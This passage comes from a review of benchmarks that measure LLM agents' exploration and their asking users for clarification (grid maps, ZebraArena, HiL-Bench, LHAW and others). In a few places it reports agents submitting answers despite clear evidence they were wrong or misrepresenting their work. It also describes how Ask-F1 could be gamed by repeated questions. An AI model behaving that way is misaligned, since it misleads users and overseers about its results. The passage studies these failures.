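- **c** is the number of independent loops in the path. It equals the number of different connections between cells that the agent has used, minus the number of different cells, plus one.
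- **e** adds one for each time the agent crosses the same connection beyond the second.
- **n** adds one for each visit to the same cell beyond the second.

The measure allows two crossings of each connection because an agent that enters a dead end has to walk back out. Classical methods for exploring an unknown graph cross each connection at most twice.

The full rule has four steps, applied in order:

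1. If the move makes progress, it is not an error.
2. If it has no gain, it is an error.
3. If it has a gain and there is only one useful destination, it is not an error.
4. If it has a gain and there are several useful destinations, it is an error only if S rises.

Errors in Case 1 count as exploration errors, errors in Cases 2 and 3 count as exploitation errors, and errors in Case 4 count as both.

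As an example, take a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. The agent started in cell 2 and has walked through 3 to 4. Cells 1 and 5 are frontier cells and nothing is pending, so this is Case 1. The agent now makes five moves:

| Move | Closer to | c | e | n | S | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 → 3 | Cell 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 3 → 4 | Cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 4 → 3 | Cell 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
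| 3 → 4 | Cell 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 4 → 5 | Enters cell 5 | – | – | – | Resets to 0 | No |

On the third move, the agent crosses the connection between cells 3 and 4 for the third time, so e rises to 1. On the fourth move, it crosses the connection again and is in cell 4 for the third time, counting its starting position. Two of the five moves are errors, which gives an exploration error of 0.4. The first two moves were equally pointless, but the rule treats them as a single change of mind and doesn't count them as errors.

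Now suppose the goal is in cell 2 and the agent has just completed its last prerequisite in cell 4. The same walk falls under Case 2, with cell 2 as the only useful destination. The first and third moves are fine, but the second and fourth are exploitation errors because they lead away from the goal. The fifth move also leads away from the goal, but it isn't an error under the rule as written, because entering a new cell counts as progress. An agent could therefore put off a goal it is ready to complete and keep entering new cells without making an error.

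The error count is also low for agents that walk in circles. Suppose an agent goes twice round a block of four cells that it has already visited, and each step happens to bring it closer to some destination. The end of the first lap closes a loop, so c rises to 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. The second lap uses the same connections and cells, so S rises again only when the agent reaches its starting cell for the third time. Only two of the eight wasted moves count as errors. The count is close to a minimum because it includes only moves that no reasonable strategy would include.

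### What the error rates predict

The exploration error is the number of exploration errors divided by the number of steps in Cases 1 and 4. The exploitation error is the number of exploitation errors divided by the number of steps in Cases 2, 3 and 4. Park and colleagues tested 13 models, ranging from GPT-4.1 nano to Claude Opus 4.6, on nine kinds of map. Success tended to fall as the exploration error rose, and a straight line fitted to the logarithm of that error accounted for about 95% of the variation in success between models (R² = 0.947). A line fitted to the logarithm of the exploitation error accounted for less than 1% (R² = 0.006).

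Part of the first result follows from the design, since an agent can't complete tasks that it hasn't found. Failure may also lead to errors, because an agent that gets stuck keeps moving until its budget runs out, and those extra steps raise its error rate. General ability presumably matters too. Still, instructing GPT-4.1 to explore raised its success, so exploration probably accounts for some of the relationship.

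An agent can have a low exploitation error and still usually fail to reach the goal. On one set of four maps, GPT-4.1 acted sensibly on what it found, with an exploitation error of only 0.017, but it reached the goal in just 15% of episodes because it rarely found enough.

The rates are also poorly suited to ranking agents. Park and colleagues warn that the rates' denominators depend on the path each agent takes. Suppose two agents each make two exploitation errors, but one completes its pending tasks in 10 steps and the other takes 40 because it explores first. Their rates are 0.2 and 0.05, although the second agent handled its pending tasks no better. Even the same model can have different rates. GPT-4.1 has an exploration error of 0.123 in one of the comparisons and 0.297 in another, with 63% success in both.

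The measure is more useful for describing how agents behave. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the goal every time, but Gemini explored considerably more in the second half of its episodes. When two equally short routes led to the goal, Claude went back through familiar cells while Gemini went through new ones. Neither choice was wrong, but the difference would matter in an environment where exploring takes many resources or is intrusive.

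Another way to separate the two failures is to calculate the best reward achievable with the information the agent collected, as *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) does. Suppose the best possible reward is 10, the best achievable from what the agent discovered is 7, and the agent earned 4. The agent then lost 3 points to poor exploration and another 3 to poor exploitation. This method measures both failures in the same units as the final result, but it requires an environment simple enough to compute the optimum.

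### Comparing queries with an optimum

Logic puzzles are simple enough to measure how well an agent searches for missing information. In a zebra puzzle, the solver must work out who lives in each of a row of houses, along with each house's colour, pet and other attributes. The full set of clues fits only one arrangement. *ZebraArena* (Zhao, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) withholds between one and six clues, so that several arrangements remain possible. The agent can ask whether a particular house has a particular attribute, or whether a relation holds, such as two people being neighbours, and it always gets a correct yes or no.

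Zhao and colleagues treat the number of withheld clues, K*, as the theoretical minimum number of queries needed to solve a puzzle. On medium-sized puzzles, GPT-5 gave the right answer about 99% of the time. They report that it made 70–270% more queries than the minimum, though their detailed results for these puzzles give a range of 108–274%. With four clues missing and both kinds of question allowed, GPT-5 solved every puzzle but made an average of 14.9 queries, compared with the minimum of four.

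Some of this excess is to be expected, because the agent doesn't know which clues are missing and can reach the minimum only by asking exactly the right questions. If a house might contain any of four pets, a "no" about one of them still leaves three. Zhao and colleagues use a fairer measure, the number of *effective* queries, which are those that ruled out at least one remaining arrangement. In the four-clue puzzles, GPT-5 made 7.4 effective queries on average. The smaller GPT-5-mini made 7.5, but only 8.4 calls in total, and it still solved 98.8% of the puzzles. The practical minimum is therefore probably nearer to seven or eight than to four. GPT-5 could already have deduced the answers to about half of its calls. When the prompt set a budget of four calls, GPT-5 made 7.5 and solved 97.7% of the puzzles.

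A low number of queries isn't a good sign in itself. On the largest puzzles, with six clues missing, Gemini 2.5 Pro made only 1.7 times the minimum number of calls, compared with 4.4 times for GPT-5. But it solved 21.5% of them and GPT-5 solved all of them. (The abstract gives GPT-5 an accuracy of 60% on hard puzzles, which doesn't match the detailed results of 93–100% on large ones.)

The puzzles also expose lucky guesses. The visible clues always leave at least two possible arrangements, so an agent that answers without a query must be guessing. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, answered without a query in 46% of the small puzzles with one missing clue. Based on the published percentages, it was right in nearly half of those cases. Of the 236 medium puzzles with one missing clue, GPT-5 answered nine without any valid query, and by the same calculation, six of those answers were correct.

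### Coverage, and what the agent learned

The grid and the puzzles both give the agent a goal. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) instead place an agent in an unfamiliar world and tell it only to find out as much as it can in up to 100 steps. They use three text environments: ALFWorld, a simulated household; ScienceWorld, where the agent can run simple experiments; and TextCraft, where it gathers materials and combines them into objects.

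The measure, *exploration checkpoint coverage*, is the percentage of a game's checkpoints that the agent covers. A program reads the game's internal state and lists the checkpoints, which are places, important objects and *affordances* (things the agent can do there, such as opening a drawer). It then searches the text of the episode, without using a language model as a judge, to find which of these the agent reached, examined or carried out. If a house has 20 checkpoints and the agent covers 12, its coverage is 60%.

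To find out whether coverage is useful, Ye and colleagues had each explorer write up what it had learned and gave the notes to the same small model, Qwen3-4B, which then attempted tasks in that world. The results are averages over the three environments:

| Explorer | Coverage | Effect of its notes on task success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
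| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 points |

Notes from a shallow exploration were slightly worse than having no notes. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because a stronger model probably also writes clearer notes. Some of the low scores came from agents that stopped early. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B used about 19 of its 100 steps on average, and GPT-4.1 used about 25.

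The prompt tells the agent to explore systematically, so the test measures whether it can explore when asked, not whether it would do so unprompted during a task. Coverage also rewards the agent for inspecting more of its environment, whether or not it needs to. That makes sense for an agent getting to know a house, but a billing agent that opened every customer's record before issuing one refund would score very well on coverage while needlessly invading many people's privacy.

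Coverage measures what the agent came across but doesn't show how much of it the agent retained. In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) test what agents retain with a method called Task2Quiz. They choose tasks in a TextWorld game that together lead the agent through as much of the world as possible. After completing them, the agent takes a quiz about where objects are, which rooms connect and in which direction, which key fits which lock, and whether things are locked or open. The test has 30 worlds and 1,967 questions.

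The models that completed the most tasks did not do best on the quiz. GPT-5.1 completed 69% of the tasks and answered 50% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3-32B completed 34% and answered 59%. Liu and colleagues conclude that task success is a poor measure of how well an agent understands its environment.

However, if the agent never did anything that could have revealed the answer to a quiz question, Liu and colleagues change the correct answer to "non-answerable". This is fair to the agent, but it means that the quiz doesn't reward exploration, because an agent that saw less just gets more questions whose correct answer is "non-answerable". This may partly explain Qwen3-32B's lead.

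It also weakens their conclusion that the main bottleneck is a lack of exploration. They base this largely on questions about hidden properties, such as whether a box is locked, which the agent can learn only by trying to open it. GPT-5.1 got 36% of these right, compared with 63% of the questions about location. But if GPT-5.1 had never tried the box, it could still have answered correctly by recognising that it didn't know. Its wrong answers therefore suggest that it forgot what it had seen, or claimed to know something it hadn't checked.

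### Searching too little and too much

An agent can also search badly by settling too soon. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) introduces three tasks with traps for agents that settle early. In each task, the agent has a fixed number of queries, and its score is the best value it finds divided by the best value available.

- **HillSearch** hides a curve with many moderate peaks and one that is very high but narrow. Each query reveals the height at one point.
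- **TreeSearch** hides rewards along the branches of a tree. Some branches start well and then hardly improve, while others start badly and climb steadily to the highest rewards. The agent can only query points next to ones that it has already seen.
- **MaxSatSearch** asks for true-or-false settings of a set of variables, and reports how many hidden conditions each attempt satisfies. One condition carries much more weight than the others. Its variables appear nowhere else, so the agent gets no hint that it is getting warmer.

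JafariRaviz and colleagues compared the models with programs a few lines long. The HillSearch program uses 80% of its queries on points spread across the whole range and the rest near the best point found so far. The TreeSearch program picks each next point at random, favoring points that follow a high reward. In TreeSearch, GPT-5 reached 58% of the maximum with 36 queries and 77% with 60, while the program reached 94% and 97%. GPT-5 was closer to the program in HillSearch, at 85% against 94% with 36 queries, and in MaxSatSearch, at 68% against 77%.

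In the individual episodes examined, Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, spent most of its HillSearch queries around an early peak. In TreeSearch, once it entered a branch, it tended to follow that branch to the end. Larger models weren't always better. Qwen3-4B, far smaller than GPT-5, reached 95% in TreeSearch with 60 queries. The designers planted the traps and wrote the simple programs knowing where the traps were. The experiment shows that models fall into such traps, but it can't show how often real tasks contain them.

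Readings in these three tasks are exact, so an agent never has a reason to repeat one. Laboratory measurements are noisy, so a high reading may reflect a good candidate or just luck. Suppose ten candidates all have a true value of 50, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten readings will be about 65 on average. An agent that trusts that reading will overestimate the candidate by about 15, so some re-testing is worthwhile.

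In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) tested how five language models divide a fixed budget between testing new candidates and re-testing old ones. Their simulated laboratory, Wellocate, uses an artificial landscape and two real sets of protein measurements, which they scrambled so that no model could answer from memory. Three of the models spent most of their budget on re-testing. On the artificial landscape, one model made the opposite mistake of trusting single readings, and all five made a worse final choice than a basic scripted strategy did.

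These models re-tested excessively partly because they had run short of new candidates to try. When Karim and Keon supplied a list of untried ones, the models re-tested less, and on the protein data two of them made much better choices. Counting an agent's checks is therefore a poor way to measure how careful it is, since an agent may run a check in place of a more useful one. The same applies to GPT-5's redundant questions in ZebraArena and to the small model in Ding and colleagues' experiments that always ran a test before trying the real code.

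### Recent progress on unfamiliar games

Many of the models in these experiments are old by the standards of late 2026, and Park and colleagues' grid was already too easy for the best models they tested. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives a better idea of recent progress. The games have no written instructions, so the player must work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends partly on how many actions the player takes compared with people, so aimless wandering lowers it.

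The foundation launched the test in March 2026. People could solve every game, but the leading models scored under 1% in the launch results. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. ARC Prize verified the 100% score, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

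Findings such as GPT-5's poor results in TreeSearch should therefore not be taken as evidence of what current models can do. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores also differed by about 30 points because of the harness, so any comparison between agents on a search test has to use the same harness or report it as part of the agent.

### Symbolic worlds and realistic ones

The random task names on the grid and the scrambled protein data both keep agents from relying on prior knowledge instead of searching, as they might with GSM-Agent's public word problems. A symbolic world makes it much easier to tell why an agent failed. But in real use, knowing where to look is a large part of searching well. A good billing agent goes straight to the charge records, rather than systematically checking every source, including the holiday calendar, because it knows that order numbers are usually kept there.

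Some evidence suggests that symbolic tests miss a real strength of language models. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) found that the models helped explore large sets of options with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest promising candidates. The models did worse than a simple linear regression at exploiting data they already had, so replacing the descriptions with random codes would have hidden their only strength in the study.

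Park and colleagues tested models on the same maps with tasks named either by random codes or by meaningful names from pasta recipes, such as "Tomato Pasta". With the recipe names, GPT-4.1's success rose from 15% to 45% and its exploration error fell from 0.284 to 0.177. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded 25% of the time with either set of names, but with the recipe names its exploration error rose from 0.181 to 0.241 and its exploitation error fell from 0.091 to 0.015. A ranking of the two models by success or exploration error would therefore depend on the names, with Gemini ahead on codes and GPT-4.1 ahead on recipe names. The exact numbers don't mean much because there were only four maps.

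Running both versions is probably best where feasible, because the difference in results shows how much the agent relies on what it already knows, though not whether it notices when that knowledge is wrong. Ye and colleagues tested this by altering the ALFWorld households in three ways. They moved objects to unexpected places, such as a mug from the kitchen counter to a bedroom drawer. They changed what an action requires, for instance by closing a container that is normally open. They also added decoys, such as extra books in a task about one particular book. A model trained only to complete the ordinary tasks did substantially worse in the altered households. The agent should still look for the mug in the kitchen first, and the test is whether it looks elsewhere when the mug isn't there.

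## Measuring when agents ask a person for help

If a customer would rather have store credit than a refund but hasn't said so, a billing agent can find out only by asking her. To test whether agents ask, a benchmark needs someone to answer their questions thousands of times, in roughly the same way each time. Designers therefore use a *simulated user*, a program (usually a language model) that replies in place of a person.

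### Fixed replies and free replies

HiL-Bench's ask_human tool returns a stored answer only when a question targets a blocker. To check this, Trinh and colleagues use Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to compare each question with a description of each blocker in the task and sample questions about that blocker. If nothing matches, the tool returns "irrelevant question". Overly broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question that covers several blockers gets the answer to only one.

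In LHAW, Pu and colleagues have GPT-4.1 play a user who had complete instructions in mind but sent a version with details missing. GPT-4.1 receives both versions and a list of the missing details, and it has more freedom in how it replies because it answers in its own words. On the MCP-Atlas tasks, it may reveal only what the complete instructions contain. If the agent asks for several things at once, the simulated user gives the ones it has and says it isn't sure about the rest.

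Suppose a task doesn't say which file to use or what to call the output, and the agent asks about both at once. LHAW's user can supply both details in one reply, while HiL-Bench's tool supplies at most one. Fixed replies are easier to reproduce and score than free replies, which are closer to a conversation but can differ between runs, even for the same question.

Fixed replies can still go wrong, because a model decides which questions get one. Trinh and colleagues found that Llama accepted 91% of the questions that human labelers judged acceptable. If that rate applied to each question independently, an agent that asked one acceptable question about each of four blockers would get all four answers at the first attempt only 69% of the time (0.91⁴). The agent could rephrase a rejected question, but the rejection would still lower its score. To reduce such errors, the researchers added sample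 questions to the tasks where Llama rejected too many good ones.

### Precision, recall and Ask-F1

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions with two percentages:

- **Question precision** is the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker.
- **Blocker recall** is the share of the task's blockers that those questions resolve.

Trinh and colleagues combine them into a single score:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

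Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions and resolves four of a task's five blockers. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 4/50, or 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 ÷ 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%.

The formula has a loophole because it counts any question that targets a blocker as relevant, even if the agent already has the answer. Suppose the agent in the example spends its other 46 questions rephrasing the four that worked. Its precision is then 100% and its Ask-F1 is 88.9%, although the person still has to deal with 50 questions.

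The published averages suggest that agents didn't raise their scores by repeating questions. Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.5 questions per database task, of which 54.3%, or about 2.4, were relevant. It resolved 61.2% of an average of four blockers, which is also about 2.4. The two figures nearly match for all four models in the main experiment, on both kinds of task, so either the agents hardly ever repeated themselves or the scoring program ignores repeats. The risk is greater for an agent trained to raise its Ask-F1, but the reward that Trinh and colleagues used for training penalises repeats.

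Ask-F1 also penalizes needless questions and unresolved blockers equally, though they often aren't equally harmful. If a task has four blockers, an agent that asks eight questions and resolves all four scores 66.7%, the same as an agent that asks two questions and resolves two blockers. The first agent can finish the task, while the second still has to guess twice. And because every HiL-Bench task has at least three blockers, the benchmark can't measure whether an agent asks needless questions when it already has everything it needs.

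### What HiL-Bench found

The success columns below give the share of tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the answers supplied and then with only the ask_human tool.

| Model | Answers supplied | With ask_human | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
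| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| **Software tasks** | | | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

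Part of the size of these falls comes from the benchmark's design rather than the agents' judgment. An agent has to resolve every blocker to pass, so it can ask about most of them and still fail most tasks. If Claude had a 61.2% chance of resolving each of four blockers, independently of the others, it would resolve all four in only 14% of attempts. It would do so in at least one of three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to its actual success rate of 39.3%.

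Ask-F1 didn't predict success on the software tasks. Claude had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models and the highest success rate, though all the success rates were so low that the order may be due to chance.

Trinh and colleagues also had a language model sort more than 3,600 failures by cause, and they describe a different pattern for each family of models. The two GPT models seldom noticed that information was missing, so they carried on with false beliefs. In one case, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Giving these models the ask_human tool barely changed how they failed. Gemini asked many broad questions on the database tasks, 6.6 per task, but stalled much less once it could ask. They report that Claude often recognised that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

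The evidence for the pattern in Claude is limited to 20 database failures in which Claude pursued the wrong goal or misrepresented its work. In nine of them (45%), Claude submitted an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong. But Claude couldn't ask a person for help in those runs because they had no ask_human tool. With the tool, the share was 40% for Claude, 35% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 31% for Gemini. In samples of 20 to 35, these differences hardly distinguish Claude from the other models.

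The GPT models showed a clearer pattern, but it didn't last. In a later comparison of ten models by Trinh and colleagues, GPT-5.5 had the highest blocker recall and Ask-F1 (both 53%) across both kinds of task. It solved 29% of the tasks, compared with 9% for GPT-5.4 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.7. By December 2026, the best models on the benchmark's public leaderboard were solving nearly 80%.

### The gain from each question

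LHAW measures how much an agent's questions achieve. Pu and colleagues run each altered task with and without the ask_user tool. They take the improvement in success, in percentage points, and divide it by the number of questions the agent asked in all its runs. These are the results for the 100 MCP-Atlas variants, with success again meaning at least one success in three attempts:

| Model | Runs with a question | Success without the tool | Success with the tool | Gain per question |
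|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gained 32 points, or 32 more solved variants out of 100. Sonnet asked 186 questions, about six for each extra variant solved, while GPT-5.2 asked roughly 480, or about 15 for each. This is the main evidence that GPT-5.2 asks too many questions. A language model that reviewed the transcripts also flagged excessive questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 runs that contained any questions, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

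The same habit of asking often helped GPT-5.2 on the software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. It asked in 81% of runs, and its success rose from 69% to 91%. No other model asked in more than 12% of runs or gained more than 4 points. GPT-5.2 had more room to improve, however, because it had solved none of the outcome-critical variants in that set without asking.

Gain per question is a useful measure, but it can be compared safely only between models on the same set of tasks. Running the same agent on twice as many tasks would double the number of questions and leave the percentage gain unchanged, so the ratio would halve. The measure also makes agents that rarely ask look better than they are. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest figure in the study, 0.24, on tasks from TheAgentCompany, where it asked in 18% of runs and gained 4.8 points, or about four of 85 variants.

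A difference that small could easily be noise. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3 Flash never used the ask_user tool, yet its average score for partial progress was 7 points higher when the tool was available.

### Too many questions or too few

Pu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 asks too many questions, whereas Trinh and colleagues found that its successors GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 ask too few. The models may really differ, as GPT-5.5's higher recall suggests. But much of the conflict arises because HiL-Bench tasks require more questions than the MCP-Atlas variants do. GPT-5.2 asked about 1.6 questions per run on the MCP-Atlas variants, and GPT-5.4 asked a similar number in HiL-Bench, 1.7 or 1.8 per task. The MCP-Atlas variants lack 1.6 details on average, and the agent can work out some of these for itself. HiL-Bench tasks have 3.8 blockers on average, and the agent can't work out any of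 them.

The instructions probably matter as well. LHAW's prompt warns agents that an automatic grader will look for exact answers and that the task may lack critical information, and it tells them to ask for any missing details. Trinh and colleagues don't print the prompt their agents received, so it is hard to know how much those agents were encouraged to ask.

Another study shows how far the rate of asking can move. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave three of the same models an ask_user tool on TheAgentCompany tasks taken from LHAW:

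| Model | Runs with a question, Pu and colleagues | Runs with a question, Gulati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32% | 0% |

The later study used only seven of the 13 original tasks, which may account for some of the difference. The models rank in the same order in both studies, so how often a model asks compared with others may be fairly stable. The rate itself varies, so a claim that a model "asks too much" needs to specify the task and the prompt.

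### When an answer comes too late

An answer is more useful before the agent has acted on the wrong assumption. If the customer mentions store credit after the refund has gone through, the agent can no longer use the information. To measure the effect of timing, Gulati and colleagues stopped agents from asking questions and supplied the missing detail themselves, in a message that read like an afterthought from the user. They sent it at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions that the same model usually needed with complete instructions. The experiment covered 84 LHAW variants and more than 6,000 runs.

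They expected the effect to depend on how much of the agent's work rests on the missing fact:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here V(t) is the value of the answer at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions that have already depended on the missing fact. When C(t) is 60%, at most 40% of the answer's original value is left. An answer about a missing goal should lose value quickly, because the goal affects nearly everything the agent does. A missing input, such as the name of a data file, affects fewer steps, and the agent may find the file by searching.

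The results, again as success in at least one of three attempts, partly bear this out:

| Missing detail | From the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
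| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

On MCP-Atlas, telling the agent the goal 10% of the way through a task helped almost as much as including it in the original instructions, but by the 70% mark it no longer helped. The tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark comes at the first or second action. Agents should therefore clarify the goal before doing anything else.

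The abstract adds that an answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The detailed results don't support this as a general rule. On SWE-Bench Pro, even an answer at the 90% mark was much better than none. One likely reason is that an agent can rewrite code, whereas the formula assumes that it can't undo anything. On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal late made no difference. Success did fall clearly below the no-answer baseline in two other kinds of task, but there is little evidence for either. When an input was missing, success was 25% with an answer at the 90% mark and 33% with no answer, a difference of about two of the 28 combinations of model and variant. When context was missing, success was 40% with an answer at the 70% mark and 60% with no answer, a difference of one combination out of five.

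Agents rarely completed TheAgentCompany tasks even with full instructions, so these tasks provide little evidence about the best time to ask for help. This weakens another of the study's conclusions, that no model asks at the best time. Gulati and colleagues observed the timing of models' questions only on TheAgentCompany, where supplying the missing goal at any point left success within four points of the baseline. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through a task and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through, which would be too late for a missing goal on MCP-Atlas.

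An agent can't always ask early. Many of HiL-Bench's blockers become visible only once the agent has opened the right table or file, and a question before that would be a guess about what might be missing. The best time to ask is probably just after the agent has seen the gap and before it takes a step that depends on the answer.

### Vague requests prompt fewer questions than empty ones

Agents may also fail to ask because vague wording hides the gap, as Pu and colleagues suggested on the basis of success rates alone. In AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues counted how often agents actually asked:

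| What is unclear | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 13.2% | 31.8% |
| Context | 11.7% | 15.6% |
| Constraints | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The results for goals support the suggestion, since agents asked more often when the goal was missing than when it was ambiguous, with all five models and all four harnesses. In one of these runs, the agent had to set up access permissions for a shared folder but didn't know which ones. It read the policy, asked for the configuration and the final action required, and changed nothing. The difference between missing and ambiguous context was small, and it was reversed with one harness.

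Even when the goal was missing, agents asked for information in less than a third of runs. With the GLM-5.3 model in the Codex harness, 112 of 141 missing-goal runs ended with the work unfinished and no rule broken. In 55 of these the agent had asked for information, and in the other 57 it failed to finish and had not asked. A benchmark that counted every unfinished run as a sensible pause would therefore credit about twice as many runs as it should.

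The low figure for missing constraints is easier to excuse, since agents often had no hint of the rule. It still matters, because questions can prevent only the mistakes that agents think to ask about. Huang and colleagues estimate that the agents' questions addressed 37% of the recoverable failures when the goal was missing, but only 4% when the constraints were. A failure counts as recoverable if the same combination of model and harness could complete the task with full instructions. They assume that the user's reply would supply everything missing.

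The harness influenced the rate of asking at least as much as the model did. Averaged over the six incomplete or ambiguous versions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%). A model's rate of asking in one harness therefore can't be assumed to hold in another. Since only NullClaw stood out, the result doesn't show that harnesses in general matter more than models.

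### Newer models and less tidy requests

Most of these tests remove details from a carefully written task. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead has simulated users describe tasks in their own words. The agent uses a web browser to do one of 74 tasks, of which 38 involve finding information and 36 involve an action such as booking a room. GPT-5.6 Terra plays the users, 44 characters who include retired people, students and experts. Each character knows what would satisfy them but may leave out details or add conditions. The agent may ask up to five questions.

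Across nine models, average task completion fell from 68.9% with the original instructions to 44.1% with the users' versions. The agents rarely asked for the missing information. In the information tasks, where most omissions occurred, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of user-task pairs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and none of the other seven models in more than 5%.

Across 3,330 runs, the agents asked 609 questions. Only 24% were about something the user had omitted, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to the task's requirements. Some of the 53% were still useful. On the action tasks, agents asked questions in 78% of the cells in which the user wanted to review the result first, mostly to get confirmation, as a careful assistant should before sending an offer or paying for a room. Ask-F1 could not credit these questions, because it credits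 only questions about missing information.

Li and colleagues tested whether more questions would help by rerunning GPT-6 Astra with a rule that it must ask at least one question before acting. It asked 2.4 questions per cell on average, but completion on the users' requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a change well within the margin of error. On action tasks with the original, complete instructions, completion fell from 58.3% to 47.2%. Five of these tasks went from success to failure because the simulated user answered the needless questions with new conditions, and one went from failure to success.

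This is partly because missing information wasn't the main problem. In 59.9% of the cells that lost points, the agent attempted what the user asked for but got something wrong. Only 17.1% lost points solely on requirements that the user had never mentioned. In another 11.2%, the user had wanted the agent to stop early, for instance after writing a draft, and the automatic checker marked the stop as a failure. Good questions could have helped in some of the 17.1%, but an agent can also fail to use a good answer. On the information tasks, agents asked about an omitted requirement 33 times and met it in only 10 of those cases.

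### What an interruption costs

Each question takes up someone's attention and delays the work until they reply. Pu and colleagues add that too many questions wear down the user's trust. None of these studies measures the lost attention, time or trust. HiL-Bench doesn't penalize a relevant question, however long the person needs to answer it, but every irrelevant one lowers precision, even if it takes two seconds to dismiss. LHAW counts a bundle of five questions as one, although its reviewing model marks bundled questions as a fault. Many busy people would prefer the bundle to five separate interruptions.

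Pu and colleagues came closest to testing how the burden of interrupting the user affects whether an agent asks for help. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the MCP-Atlas variants with one of three notes in its prompt. The notes described the user as sitting beside the agent and waiting for questions, as busy with other work but available, or as an executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure.

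| Note about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for questions | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Busy but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Executive | 124 | 16.7 points |

The agent sensibly adjusted how often it asked questions. It averaged 0.99 questions per run when the missing detail was critical and the user was waiting, compared with 0.22 when the detail was easy to infer and the user was an executive.

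These numbers allow a rough estimate of when the extra questions are worthwhile. The score measures progress through each task, so a gain of 16.7 points over 300 runs is equivalent to about 50 completed tasks, or one for every two and a half questions. Going from the executive's 124 questions to the waiting user's 266 adds another 8.9 points, equivalent to about 27 tasks, or one for every five questions. If a completed task is worth an hour of the user's time, these additional questions are worthwhile as long as each takes less than about 11 minutes. Naming a file should take much less time than that, but interrupting a meeting may not. The estimate comes from one model and assumes that a half-finished task has half the value of a finished one, which is often too high because a half-finished spreadsheet may be useless.

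### Whether simulated users answer as people do

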